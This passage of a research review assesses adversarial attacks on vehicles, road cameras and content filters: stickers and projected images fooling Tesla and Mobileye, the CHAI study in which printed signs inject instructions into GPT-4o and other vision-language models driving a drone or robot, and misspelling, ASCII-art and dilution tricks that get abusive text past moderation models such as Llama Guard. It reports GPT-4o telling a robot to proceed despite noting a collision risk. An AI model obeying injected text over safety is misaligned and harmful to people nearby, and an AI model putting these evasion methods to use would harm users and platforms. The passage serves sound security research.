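Wang and colleagues suggest that the memory may be one major reason for the low success rate on production cars. They point out that the 6.67% they measured on the cars is much closer to the six other detectors' average after rescoring, 12.6%, than to the frame-by-frame average of 39.1%. This is weak evidence, because the rescoring assumed speeds of 25 to 35 mph and the cars were driven at 5 mph. At that speed, they had several times as many chances to store a reading, so the formula would give a rate lower than 12.6%.

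The results for individual cars also count against memory as the main explanation. C1, the only car without it, resisted all six attacks, though it should have been the easiest to fool if memory were the main protection. Both successful attacks were on C2, which stored signs for at least a minute. C1 is only one car, and it may have had a better detector or some other safeguard, but its results show that a car can resist these attacks without a long memory.

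Poor transfer is the more likely reason for C1. The attackers prepared their signs on research models, and C1's detector probably read them correctly much of the time. The same may be true of C3 and C4. If their detectors read the altered signs correctly in most frames, the cars would have displayed them with or without a memory, so the tests can't separate poor transfer from the effect of memory.

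Wang and colleagues could not inspect the software to see why C2 was more vulnerable than the research models. They suggest that its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, which would make it more likely to reject an odd-looking sign. They also suggest that production cars may use older models because new ones take a long time to get into cars. Map data probably did not affect the results, because no map would show a temporary sign on the roof of a car park.

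The two successes also show that memory can't protect a car that never reads the sign. At 5 mph, C2 had about 13 seconds to read each sign, even if it could do so only from the last 30 metres. By the formula, an attack that hides a sign in at least half of such approaches needs a success rate of about 95% in each second, so C2 must have missed those two signs almost continuously.

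## Cars and road cameras in service, and driving models that read text

Researchers have made production cars steer into the wrong lane, speed up, and brake for objects that were not there. Each demonstration involved only a few vehicles, and none gives a reliable estimate of how often the attack would work in traffic. Newer driving models that read text are not clearly safer. Some obey misleading signs, although so far researchers have shown this only with photographs, in simulators and on a small robot.

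### Demonstrations on production cars

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests by Keen Security Lab, a team at the Chinese technology company Tencent. The car was a Tesla Model S 75 with version 2.5 of the Autopilot hardware, according to Cyware. The team had already broken into the car's computer, so they could feed it images and read the results, but they treated its neural network as a black box.

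Tencent Keen Security Lab first tried to hide a lane line from a Tesla. Patches placed around the line removed it from the car's display, but even the smallest change that worked was obvious enough for a driver to notice. The lab concluded that the lane recognition was robust, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken or partly covered lines.

Creating a false line was easier. The team put a few small stickers on the road at a junction. The car, which was steering itself, detected them as a continuation of its lane and drove into the lane for oncoming traffic.

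False objects were also the greater problem for cars that store signs, but the team's explanation suggests that false lanes work for a different reason. A system that learns to recognise a lane from fragments of worn paint may also accept fragments that belong to no lane. If so, training it on more damaged lines would make real lanes harder to hide but also make false ones easier to create.

The same car used a camera to detect rain. The team raised the network's rain score from 0.01 to 0.82, well above the level that starts the wipers, by making a barely visible change to an image. They could not reproduce that change outside the computer, so they displayed a different pattern on a television in front of the windscreen, and the wipers started.

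McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reported a simpler attack on a 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X. Both cars had a camera from Mobileye, which supplies many carmakers. The researchers began with stickers that fooled their own sign classifier, and these also worked on the cars. They then removed stickers until only a strip of black tape was left on a 35 mph sign, which the camera still read as 85 mph.

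On these cars, the cruise control could set its speed from the sign reader. During the test, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. According to McAfee, this apparently happened only when the driver switched on the cruise control for the first time and in a particular way.

The tape made the 3 look more like an 8, and Mobileye objected that the change could fool human drivers too. If people also read 85, the sign is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. McAfee says many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had altered it, but that doesn't show which number they read. The test also supports the sceptics' point about simple methods, since the calculated stickers were unnecessary.

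In *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance systems), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630 PRO, a device that warns the driver, by showing them images rather than altering real signs. In the first experiments, they projected the images onto roads and other surfaces at night. In a news report with the same title, Paganini (2020) says that the Tesla slowed from 18 to 14 mph for a projected person and followed projected lane markings across a yellow line. The Mobileye device showed the driver a false speed limit.

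The group later inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital screen for less than half a second, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. The screen was the size of a television and stood on a small road, according to *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, Ben-Gurion University's copy of a report in the magazine WIRED. The researchers expected the method to work on a highway billboard but did not test it on one.

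A brief false detection was enough to stop the car, as the formula for appearing attacks predicts. The pictures contained no calculated perturbation, and the researchers said the attack required no special expertise. The result therefore adds to the evidence that false objects are dangerous, but it provides little evidence about attacks that depend on subtle changes.

### How the makers responded

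Tesla called the lane test "not a real-world concern" because a driver can take over at any time with the steering wheel or brakes. But its chief executive, Elon Musk, called the research "solid work", the South China Morning Post reported. Tesla said it had already fixed the main software flaw that let the team into the car's computer. It did not mention any change to lane recognition in its published reply.

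McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the altered speed limit sign in the autumn of 2019. Neither company announced plans to fix the existing system, but Mobileye said newer versions of its camera dealt with the problem. McAfee could not fool a 2020 car with the latest Mobileye camera, although it described its testing as very limited. By then, new Teslas no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not seem to read speed limit signs.

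Mobileye added in a statement that it had built the system to assist a human driver, and that self-driving cars would also use other information, such as maps (Beene, 2020, *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*). Steve Povolny, who led McAfee's research team, thought it "quite improbable" that anyone would use the attack before cars became fully autonomous.

Mobileye saw no flaw in its device's response to projected signs. According to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images*, the company told the researchers that the device had seen an image of a street sign, and that this was good enough. Tesla would not comment on the early experiments because the researchers had turned on an experimental stop-sign detection function. The researchers replied that this function did not affect the tests with the projected person and lanes, and they left the stop-sign demonstration out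 of that paper.

Tesla later repeated that Autopilot was only for attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel. Mirsky answered that people do not use it that way. Tesla's argument is strongest when a car drifts slowly, because the driver has time to correct it. It is weaker when a car brakes suddenly, because the driver behind may have to react before the driver in front understands what has happened. The argument does not apply to a car without a driver, although a security lead at the robotaxi company Cruise told WIRED that these pictures would not have fooled lidar.

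The later Mobileye camera resisted the tape in McAfee's brief test, but Tesla's version 3 hardware stopped for a false sign, just as version 2.5 had braked for a projected person. All of this hardware is now at least six years old. The tests on four cars from 2023 and 2024 better indicate how often stickers can hide a sign, but they do not show whether current cars would resist a false lane or a projected pedestrian.

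### A patterned car and a police camera

Researchers carried out these demonstrations to find weaknesses, but in 2026 a security professional with a personal motive tried to hide a car from Flock Safety's cameras. US police departments use these cameras to photograph passing vehicles and check their number plates against databases. *An "invisible" car?* (Cluley, 2026) describes a backlash from privacy campaigners and cases in which police stopped innocent drivers at gunpoint after a wrong match.

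Bill Swearingen, who founded the security company SIXCYBER, says he started the noRecognition project because he wanted to attend a protest without being tracked. His software generates a pattern, checks whether detection software still finds the object, and adjusts the pattern. It ran 31 million tests in about a year.

Running that many trials against a roadside camera would be impractical. Swearingen says his patterns beat 11 open-source detection algorithms, and Cluley reports that these include the software behind Flock's cameras. The surrogate may therefore have been close to the real product, which would make this transfer attack easier than most.

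In August, at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas, Swearingen drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris wrapped in one of the patterns past a live Flock camera. The camera filmed the car, but Cluley reports that its detection software logged nothing. TechSpot quotes Swearingen as saying, "We proved it was effective," although he admitted that the wheels had been a challenge.

Carscoops, a car news site, gave a less favourable account in September of tests by Swearingen and the YouTube channel Donut Media. The camera identified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen said that it would not save a photograph below 75% confidence. The camera still detected the car with its bodywork wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to make no difference. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

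According to Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, Donut Media helped to wrap the car for the August demonstration and planned to publish a video of it, so the two accounts may describe the same series of tests. If so, the success in August may also have depended on covered windows. Swearingen had a commercial interest in a good result because he was raising money on Kickstarter for clothes with similar patterns.

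Hiding a licence plate is illegal, so a driver who wants to defeat a plate camera while staying within the law has a reason to leave the plate readable and confuse the detector instead. This case therefore weakens one of the sceptics' arguments, made by Gilmer and colleagues, that such a driver would do better to hide the plate from people as well as software. People outside academic research will evidently put a lot of work into such an attack.

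The result supports the sceptics, because wrapping a car is expensive and slow, and the pattern makes the car easy for police to spot. *Fighting Flock* (Schappert, 2026) reports that other people are trying physical barriers against the cameras, a method that needs no machine learning. The Yaris is therefore good evidence that people want to evade the cameras, but it gives little evidence that a driver could rely on such a pattern every day.

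### Signs that a model obeys

Older sign readers pick from a fixed list of signs. A vision-language model can read any text in view and may treat it as an instruction. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone puts instructions into material that a model is only supposed to analyse, and the model follows them. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) carried out this attack with signs placed in front of a camera. They presented the study at SaTML 2026, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

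These signs only loosely fit the definition of an adversarial example, because people can read them and the model also reads the words correctly. The model fails because it gives the words more weight than the rest of the scene.

Burbano and colleagues tested three tasks:

- **Emergency landing.** A drone has to choose the safer of two roofs, and the attacker puts a sign on the dangerous one.
- **Driving.** A research system called DriveLM asks a model questions about pictures from six cameras and then asks what the car should do. The attacker's sign might tell it to go ahead while pedestrians are crossing.
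- **Tracking.** A drone system called CloudTrack looks for a police car that matches a description, and the attacker puts a misleading label on another car.

The experiments used two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL2.5 8B. The simulated attacker could not see the models' internals, but could query the models and knew what instructions the system gave them. A program searched for sign wording and colours that worked on a set of known images. The researchers then tried the resulting signs on new images and counted how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

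| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even without a sign. In the driving task, adding the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes than InternVL without a sign, but followed the signs more often.

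Burbano and colleagues attribute this difference to GPT-4o's better text recognition. If they are right, a model can become more vulnerable to this attack as it gets better at reading, which would count against the view that general improvements in reliability also protect against attackers. However, both models date from 2024 and neither was specially trained for these tasks, so the rates may not apply to newer or specialised models.

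The choice of words mattered more than the colours. In the tracking task, plain signs with suitable wording succeeded 86.5% of the time with GPT-4o, compared with 92.0% with optimised colours. In the landing task, however, optimising the colours raised the success rate from 25.5% to 72.8%. These comparisons come from the known images.

None of the results in the table comes from a moving vehicle. The driving pictures came from a public collection of road photographs, and the drone pictures from simulators. The "81.8% success on driverless cars" in UC Santa Cruz's own article, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, refers to the model's answers about photographs.

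In a more complete simulation, a drone flew towards the two roofs and acted on the model's choice. Without a sign, it always landed on the safe roof. With the attacker's sign on the other roof, it landed on that roof in 92% of runs.

The only test with a real vehicle used a small robot car in a university corridor. A second robot blocked its way, so the right decision was to stop. The researchers printed their signs, photographed the scene through the robot's camera in different positions and lighting, and recorded whether the model output an instruction to proceed.

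| Position of the sign | GPT-4o said go | InternVL said go |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | 4.3% | 17.4% |
| On the robot in front | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Beside the robots' path | 92.5% | 42.1% |

In one answer, GPT-4o noted that the robot could hit something if it moved forward, but told it to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. Many road cars have a separate emergency braking system, and the experiment does not show that a sign could override it.

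A car can't ignore all written instructions, because it may need to follow a temporary sign at roadworks or one held by a worker directing traffic. Its driving model has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate and who has the authority to give it. Burbano and colleagues point out that checking the source is practical in a household with a few known users, but much harder on a public street.

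### Planners that choose a path from camera images

Other new designs replace separate detection, tracking and planning steps with an *end-to-end planner*, a single learned system that turns camera images into a path. In the older design, a tracker could pick up a sign after the detector had missed it in many frames. An end-to-end planner may have no separate step to correct such errors.

In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four research planners that choose their final path in the same way. Each starts with a fixed set of possible paths, between 4,096 and 16,384 of them in three of the planners. It scores each path based on the camera images and chooses the one with the highest score. None of the four then checks separately whether the chosen path is safe.

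Suppose a planner chooses the path with the highest score, and a safe path scores 0.52 while a path that leads into another car scores 0.48. A perturbation that lowers the first score by 0.03 and raises the second by 0.03 makes the planner choose the path into the other car. This can happen even if the planner still detects that car.

In the digital version of the attack, Bouzidi and colleagues changed each value in the front camera's image by at most eight brightness levels out of 255. Depending on the planner, the share of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision rose from 1.0–11.3% to 25.8–50.7%. The attacks were white-box, and in a real car the attacker would also have to alter the camera feed. Someone with that much access might have easier ways to attack the car, since the Tencent team steered the Tesla with a wireless game controller after breaking into its computer.

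The physical version was also simulated, with software pasting a patch onto pictures of nearby vehicles, covering half of each vehicle's outline. Bouzidi and colleagues write that on one recorded drive the collision rate doubled from 16.7% to 33.3% for two planners, DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Dense. Their detailed results support this for DiffusionDrive, but show a starting rate of 8.3% for GTRS-Dense.

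All the collision rates for that drive are multiples of one twelfth, which suggests that it contained only 12 scenes. On that reading, DiffusionDrive went from two collisions to four, and GTRS-Dense from one to four. A patch with a random texture gave DiffusionDrive three. The results from a larger set of drives are more informative:

| Planner | Collisions, no patch | Random patch | Patch designed to attack |
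|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The patch clearly affected DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Aug but made little difference to GTRS-DP. GTRS-Dense had the lowest collision rate of the four models under attack, although it had performed very badly on the single drive.

These planners also make serious mistakes when nobody interferes with their cameras. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that DiffusionDrive crashed in 37.5% of difficult simulated traffic scenes with unaltered images. Retraining it on scenes designed around its weaknesses reduced this to 19.2%. The two studies used different scenes, so their rates are not directly comparable, but a planner that crashes this often poorly represents the software in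 a road car.

### Stripes and the distance to an obstacle

A further weakness affects the measurement of distance. Some vehicles and robots use a stereo camera, which consists of two cameras side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two pictures, and the difference, called the *disparity*, is larger for nearby objects. For two parallel cameras, the distance is

Z = f · B / d,

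where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras and d is the disparity in pixels.

To find the disparity d, the software has to match each point in one picture with the same point in the other. Repeated shapes make this difficult because several points look alike. For a fence 15 metres away, seen by cameras 0.3 metres apart with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the correct disparity is 20 pixels. If the posts are 10 pixels apart in the picture and the software matches a post with its neighbour, it may get a disparity of 30 pixels and put the fence at 10 metres. A mismatch in the other direction gives 10 pixels and a distance of 30 metres.

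University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how a team led by Sara Rampazzi tested this weakness with two universities in Japan. The researchers found it in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one driving test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system behind it judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking.

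The team used simulations and a real vehicle at a closed test site, so the evidence is more realistic than the planner tests. However, the university gives no success rates and names no production car.

Rampazzi says that the same errors can occur without an attacker, because fences and other regularly spaced objects also confuse the systems. These errors have the same cause as those the attack produces, unlike many of the everyday errors discussed earlier. This supports the view that attacks can expose a general fault, at least for this kind of sensor. The team also developed software changes that address the matching problem.

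### Which vehicles use these models

The driving systems in the *CHAI* and planner experiments were research software. Burbano and colleagues say some commercial drone controllers and autonomous vehicles let users install general-purpose vision-language models. This makes the attack relevant to such products, but they did not test one.

Bouzidi and colleagues say that commercial-grade systems already include planners of the kind they attacked, and cite Waymo's MotionDiffuser and Nvidia's Cosmos. Neither example shows that a car in service uses such a planner. MotionDiffuser is a published research method for predicting how road users will move, and Cosmos is a family of models that can generate simulated scenes for training robots and vehicles. The collision rates therefore describe a possible weakness in future cars, or in current cars with undisclosed designs, and can't be used to estimate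 the risk in any particular car on sale.

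## Do small changes get abusive text past filters?

Small changes often get abusive text past a single classifier, and the simplest ones require no knowledge of the model. Filters built on large language models catch many more misspelt words but still miss text whose meaning depends on how it looks on the page. The evidence supports the view that this weakness is easy to exploit, at least in the classifier itself, and the sceptics' point that attackers rarely need calculated perturbations. None of the main studies measured how long an altered post stays up on a live platform.

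### From text to a score

A toxicity classifier estimates how likely a text is to be abusive. Software first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The classifier turns each token into a list of numbers called an *embedding* and combines these lists into a score, usually between 0 and 1. The filter flags any text that scores above a threshold the platform chooses.

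A misspelling that a reader barely notices can change the tokens completely. If the fixed list contains "kitchen" but not "kithcen", the software might split the misspelt word into "kit", "hc" and "en", none of which has much to do with kitchens. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) explain in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* that swapping two letters can affect the pieces of each word differently, so a model may find no general pattern to learn from.

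The simplest kind of classifier gives each token a value v and adds these values to a starting value b:

s = b + v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ.

The logistic function then turns s into a probability. Let b be −3, and suppose a sentence contains one insult with a value of 5 and other words with a value of 0. Then s is 2, and the probability of abuse is 88%. If a misspelling breaks the insult into pieces with a value of 0, s falls to −3 and the probability to 5%. This single visible change removes nearly all the evidence, unlike in the earlier image example, where thousands of tiny changes added up to a large one.

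Adding harmless words can have a similar effect on a classifier that averages its tokens' values. Suppose s is the average value minus 1, and a four-word sentence contains one insult with a value of 12 and three neutral words with a value of 0. The average is 3, s is 2, and the probability is again 88%. Adding eight more neutral words lowers the average to 1 and the probability to 50%. Real classifiers reduce this problem by also using the strongest signal in the text, or by giving some words more weight than others.

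Researchers have tested five main kinds of change:

- **Misspelling** swaps, repeats or separates letters.
- **Look-alike characters** replace letters with similar symbols from other alphabets.
- **Word substitution** replaces a telling word with a synonym or slang.
- **Added harmless words** dilute the abusive ones.
- **Text drawn as a picture** arranges ordinary characters into large letter shapes, so that no token spells out the message.

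### Early tests on Perspective and research classifiers

Perspective, a service from Google and its Jigsaw unit, scores comments for toxicity. Its developers trained it on comments that panels of ten people had rated. Soon after its launch, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues tried to lower the scores of nine sample phrases from its demonstration website (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, 2017). Small misspellings or added punctuation and spaces reduced the scores from 79–91% to 2–20%.

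The team also found that a change to a word tended to work in other phrases, so an attacker could reuse it. When they added "not" to the original phrases, the scores stayed between 65% and 84%, even where the negation removed the insult. Perspective apparently responded more to individual words than to the meaning of the sentence.

A test of nine phrases can show that a weakness exists, but not how common it is. The researchers chose the edits by hand and did not ask other people to rate the results. They also found Perspective somewhat robust to random misspellings, so an attacker might need several attempts. They suggested temporarily blocking users whose comments the filter repeatedly flags.

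Kurita and colleagues ran a larger test in which the attacker could not see the classifier's scores. They used public comments to compile a list of 50,000 words associated with toxicity, then automatically altered those words wherever they appeared and added harmless words to each text. They measured *recall*, the share of toxic texts that a classifier catches. For a classifier based on BERT, a Google language model, recall fell from 91% to 60% on Wikipedia comments and from 72% to 34% on tweets. For the simplest classifier they tested, it fell from 82% to 34% on the Wikipedia comments.

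Ten people rated 200 comments, 100 of them toxic, to check that the altered texts were still abusive. Their 800 ratings showed no statistically significant loss of toxicity. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the other 100 comments had little toxicity to lose, and a small sample can miss a moderate effect.

*On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan, 2022) studied word substitution, which a spell checker can't simply reverse. The researchers used one classifier as a surrogate to choose replacement words, then tested the altered tweets on other classifiers. On one standard set of tweets, the share of offensive tweets the main classifiers caught fell by 11 to 46 percentage points. Perspective caught 68% of the original tweets and between 34% and 53% of the altered ones, depending on the method.

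The replacements sometimes changed the meaning. Rusert and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge 50 altered tweets from a second set. By majority vote, 70% were easy to read, compared with 74% of the originals. Only 62% fully kept their meaning, and another 34% kept part of it. Some of the tweets that escaped detection may therefore no longer have conveyed the original abuse.

In the same study, an attack with look-alike characters lowered detection by an average of 37 percentage points. Simply converting unusual characters to standard letters first reduced the loss to 7 points.

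Perspective had a major update in 2022, so results from 2017 don't describe the later service. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) still found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories of toxic language after the update.

### TaeBench and the texts that filters already missed

Success rates depend on which texts the researchers attack. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, a 2023 paper by Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues at Amazon, reports success rates above 98% against classifiers that assign several toxicity labels at once. The team attacked only texts that the classifier had caught, and could query it to choose each change. The rate is therefore the share of caught texts that the attack got through, and excludes texts the classifier had missed from the start.

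Attack programs also produce many invalid examples. A program may replace an insult with a compliment and count it as a success when the classifier correctly labels the new text harmless. In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) tried to remove such mistakes. They ran 25 versions of published attacks on three research classifiers and collected 936,742 altered texts. After automatic checks for duplicates, grammar, naturalness and toxicity, 264,672 remained.

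People then judged samples of 200 texts. Before filtering, 88.5% were toxic and 79.6% seemed natural. After filtering, the figures were 94.2% and 86.0%.

The researchers tested four filters that the attacks had not been designed to fool: the open-source classifier detoxify, OpenAI's moderation service, Meta's Llama Guard, and Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails run with GPT-3.5. For the first three, they also reported how much unaltered toxic text each missed.

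| Filter | Wikipedia comments missed, unaltered | Altered | Tweets missed, unaltered | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| detoxify | 9.1% | 36.2% | 17.8% | 36.1% |
| OpenAI moderation | 24.1% | 21.7% | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Llama Guard | 43.8% | 77.2% | 26.8% | 67.4% |
| NeMo Guardrails | not given | 8.9% | not given | 7.3% |

The highest success rate, 77.2%, includes text that Llama Guard might have missed anyway. Let c be the share of unaltered texts that a filter catches and a the share of those that an attack gets through. If missed texts stay missed, the total share missed is

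(1 − c) + c·a.

Llama Guard caught 56.2% of the unaltered Wikipedia comments and missed 77.2% of the altered ones, so about 59% of the comments that it would otherwise have caught got through. For detoxify, the figure is about 30%. OpenAI's service missed slightly fewer altered comments than unaltered ones, so the attack had no visible effect on its performance on these comments.

These estimates may be too low because the altered texts came from comments that the research classifiers had caught, and those comments were probably easier to detect than the average toxic comment. An exact comparison would need each filter's result for the original version of every altered text.

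NeMo Guardrails seems the most robust, and some of its apparent failures may be correct, since about 6% of the filtered texts were not toxic. But in two sets of harmless altered texts, it flagged 60.3% of the Wikipedia comments and 49.6% of the tweets. The researchers designed these texts to cause false alarms, so the rates for ordinary posts would probably be lower. Still, its low miss rate may come partly from flagging too much.

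Zhu and colleagues then used TaeBench for adversarial training. The share of altered toxic texts that one small classifier missed fell from 75.0% to 14.6%, and its performance on ordinary comments changed little, but false alarms on harmless altered texts rose from 56.4% to 75.1%. Training on a balanced mix that also included harmless altered texts lowered false alarms to 53.0%, and the classifier missed 16.3% of altered toxic texts. For detoxify, balanced training cut misses from 54.3% to 22.9% and raised false alarms from 1.6% to 4.0%.

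The test texts were new, but they came from the same 25 attack versions as the training texts. The improvement therefore shows that a classifier can learn to handle the kinds of change it was trained on, but is weaker evidence that it could handle a new kind.

### Language models as moderators

A platform can also use a general-purpose language model to judge whether a post is abusive. The model's training data includes many misspellings and much slang, and it can work out an altered word from the rest of the sentence. *Evading Toxicity Detection with ASCII-art* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) compared general models with dedicated filters. The table gives the share of altered toxic phrases each missed.

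| System | Misspelling | Look-alike characters | Split words | Added words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16% | 4% | 0% | 20% |
| o3-mini | 8% | 12% | 0% | 20% |
| Perspective | 48% | 100% | 28% | 8% |
| OpenAI moderation | 72% | 100% | 60% | 68% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 92% | 96% | 92% | 96% |

All these rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests that the researchers used only about 25 phrases for each kind of change. So a difference of a few points means little, but the gap between OpenAI's two general models and its moderation service is large. Size and training matter too, since some open general models did poorly. Meta's Llama 3.3, for example, missed 88% of the phrases with look-alike characters.

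Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, found a similar pattern when they tried three older attacks that make small edits. The attacks succeeded between 5% and 13% of the time against four general models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Amazon Nova), about 33% of the time against Perspective, and 62% of the time against the smaller version of ShieldGemma, an open filter from Google.

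Ordinary misses again seem to account for part of these rates. Perspective failed to flag 6% to 38% of the unaltered sentences, depending on the type of harm, so the small edits may have added little. GPT-4o missed 0% to 11% of them, and edited sentences got past it 8% to 10% of the time.

Capable language models therefore weaken the case that misspelt or slightly reworded abuse is a serious danger. The results also fit the view that attacks expose a general fault, because models that understand language better resist these changes better. All the models in both studies are older than the leading models of late 2026, which may do better still.

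More platforms will soon have to choose a replacement for Perspective. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after 31 December 2026, and its operators will not help users switch to another.

Companies also use filters such as Llama Guard to screen chatbot users' messages and the chatbots' replies, and these filters can have the same weaknesses.

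### When the layout carries the message

Language models are worse at reading text that people recognize by its shape, such as ASCII art, which forms large letters out of ordinary characters. Berezin and colleagues drew each of 26 toxic phrases in 271 styles of ASCII art to make ToxASCII, a set of 7,046 samples.

Perspective, Llama Guard 3, GPT-4o, o3-mini and OpenAI's moderation service missed every sample. A few other models missed fewer, but mostly because they also flagged harmless text. When the researchers asked models to read out the hidden phrases, none recovered any, and many answered "hello" or "hello world".

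Much of this failure comes from how the text is split into tokens. A person sees how the characters line up from one row to the next, but the model receives a single sequence in which the pieces of one letter are far apart. Two programs that read text in images also failed, because they recognized the small characters instead of the large letters made from them.

A perfect success rate overstates the danger in two ways. Three people had agreed that the 26 phrases were toxic, but the study reports no test of whether people could read them in all 271 styles. Most models could also detect ASCII art in the standard styles, even though they could not read it. A platform could therefore hold such posts for review, although detection worked much less well for two styles the researchers had designed themselves. The researchers did not try showing the text to a model as an image.

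Yang and colleagues tested whether readers could recognise harmful sentences of up to ten words hidden inside positive reviews of hotels, films and products. They used layout and formatting to make the harmful words stand out. A first round with 120 people narrowed 108 designs to 21, and 250 others then read texts in those designs on their phones. On average, 80% of readers recognised the harmful content, rising to 92% for the most recognisable design.

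The researchers tried that design on ten moderation systems. Detection rates, which varied by system and type of harm, fell from between 45% and 100% for the plain sentences to between 0% and 17% for the altered ones. GPT-4o's rate fell from at least 89% to at most 4.4%. Microsoft's Azure service and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite performed best, but still missed more than 80% of the altered texts in every category. With up to three attempts, the attack succeeded every time against some systems.

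This is the strongest evidence of a gap between what people notice and what filters detect, but the readers had been warned to expect harmful language and were asked to look for it. They rarely imagined it, since similar groups reported harm in only about 3% of entirely harmless texts. People scrolling quickly through reviews would probably notice less.

Formatting also explains only part of the effect. Mixing the harmful sentence into a harmless review was enough on its own to get about 70% of texts past Perspective, and formatting raised this to 99%. Much of the result therefore comes from this dilution, which Kurita and colleagues had already tested. The formatting matters more for helping readers notice a message they might otherwise overlook.

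### Coded spelling by ordinary users

Many people who alter words online are not trying to abuse anyone. *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (Klug, Steen and Yurechko, 2023) defines *algospeak* as deliberately shortening, misspelling or replacing words in social media posts. The TikTok creators interviewed for the study used it to stop the platform from removing or quietly hiding harmless posts about subjects that seemed unwelcome there. A longer study by the same researchers, *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (Steen, Yurechko and Klug, 2023), describes interviews with 19 creators and gives a coded spelling of "lesbian" as an example of algospeak.

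The interviews show why people use algospeak, but not whether it works. Creators can't see why a post reached few viewers, and a post with a coded word might have stayed up without it. Klug and colleagues found that algospeak often made creators' posts worse but helped them avoid penalties. The evidence that it helped is the creators' own accounts.

A new spelling may get past filters only briefly. In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, Klug says that TikTok soon learns the spelling, and people then move on to other codes, images or gestures.

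In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tested how far a writer can alter a text before readers stop understanding it. They wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19 and altered one to five words in each, using seven kinds of algospeak, to produce 700 texts. They then had seven language models judge whether each text contained misinformation and, in a separate test, try to recover the original words.

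Simple respelling did little to get the statements past GPT-4o-mini, which still caught more than 80% of them when five words had unfamiliar spellings. Code words worked better. Replacing four important words with them got 80% of the statements past the same model. Even with a single code word, the model recovered the original word only 40% of the time.

Fillies and colleagues combine the two effects in one measure. If U is the share of readers who understand a text and D is the chance that the filter detects it, the writer wants to maximise

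U · (1 − D).

For statements with five respelt words, the product is below 20% even if every reader understands them, because 1 − D is below 20%. For statements with four code words, the product is at most about 32% if readers do no better than GPT-4o-mini did with one code word. For the best design in the study by Yang and colleagues, the product is at least 77%, because 92% of readers recognised the message and every system missed at least 83% of the texts.

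These figures are rough because Fillies and colleagues used language models in place of human readers. People who share a code would understand far more than the models did, and newcomers might understand less. A code that works within a group is therefore a poor way to reach a large audience. The study also did not use a live platform, and its results may not apply to insults because it tested misinformation.

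### From one classifier to a whole platform

Most of these studies sent text to a classifier or moderation service and recorded the result. A platform also applies the other layers described earlier, and even three attempts could be risky if a failed one leads to a suspension.

Human review may not help, because the altered insults in the 2017 test scored well below the range that a platform would normally send to a person to check. Such a post would probably stay up until somebody reported it.

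Other layers of moderation may catch abusive posts that classifiers miss. To find replacement words, Rusert and colleagues collected 13 million deleted tweets, and their classifiers found nothing offensive in 8.5 million of them. The researchers believe these included offensive tweets that users or moderators had flagged, but they could not tell how many, and some tweets may have been deleted for unrelated reasons.

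Abuse has to stay readable to hurt its target, so the target and other users can also recognise and report it. An altered insult in a public thread may therefore stay up only until someone reports it. Removing it does little for the target, who has already read it. In a private message, there may be nobody else to report it.

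## Image and video filters and how uploaders evade them

In the best-documented cases, people who got banned pictures and videos past filters used ordinary editing or filmed a screen. These cases support the sceptics' claim that evaders prefer simple methods, but they also show that such methods often work. In laboratory tests, calculated perturbations defeat image matching almost every time if the attacker can compute the same fingerprints as the platform.

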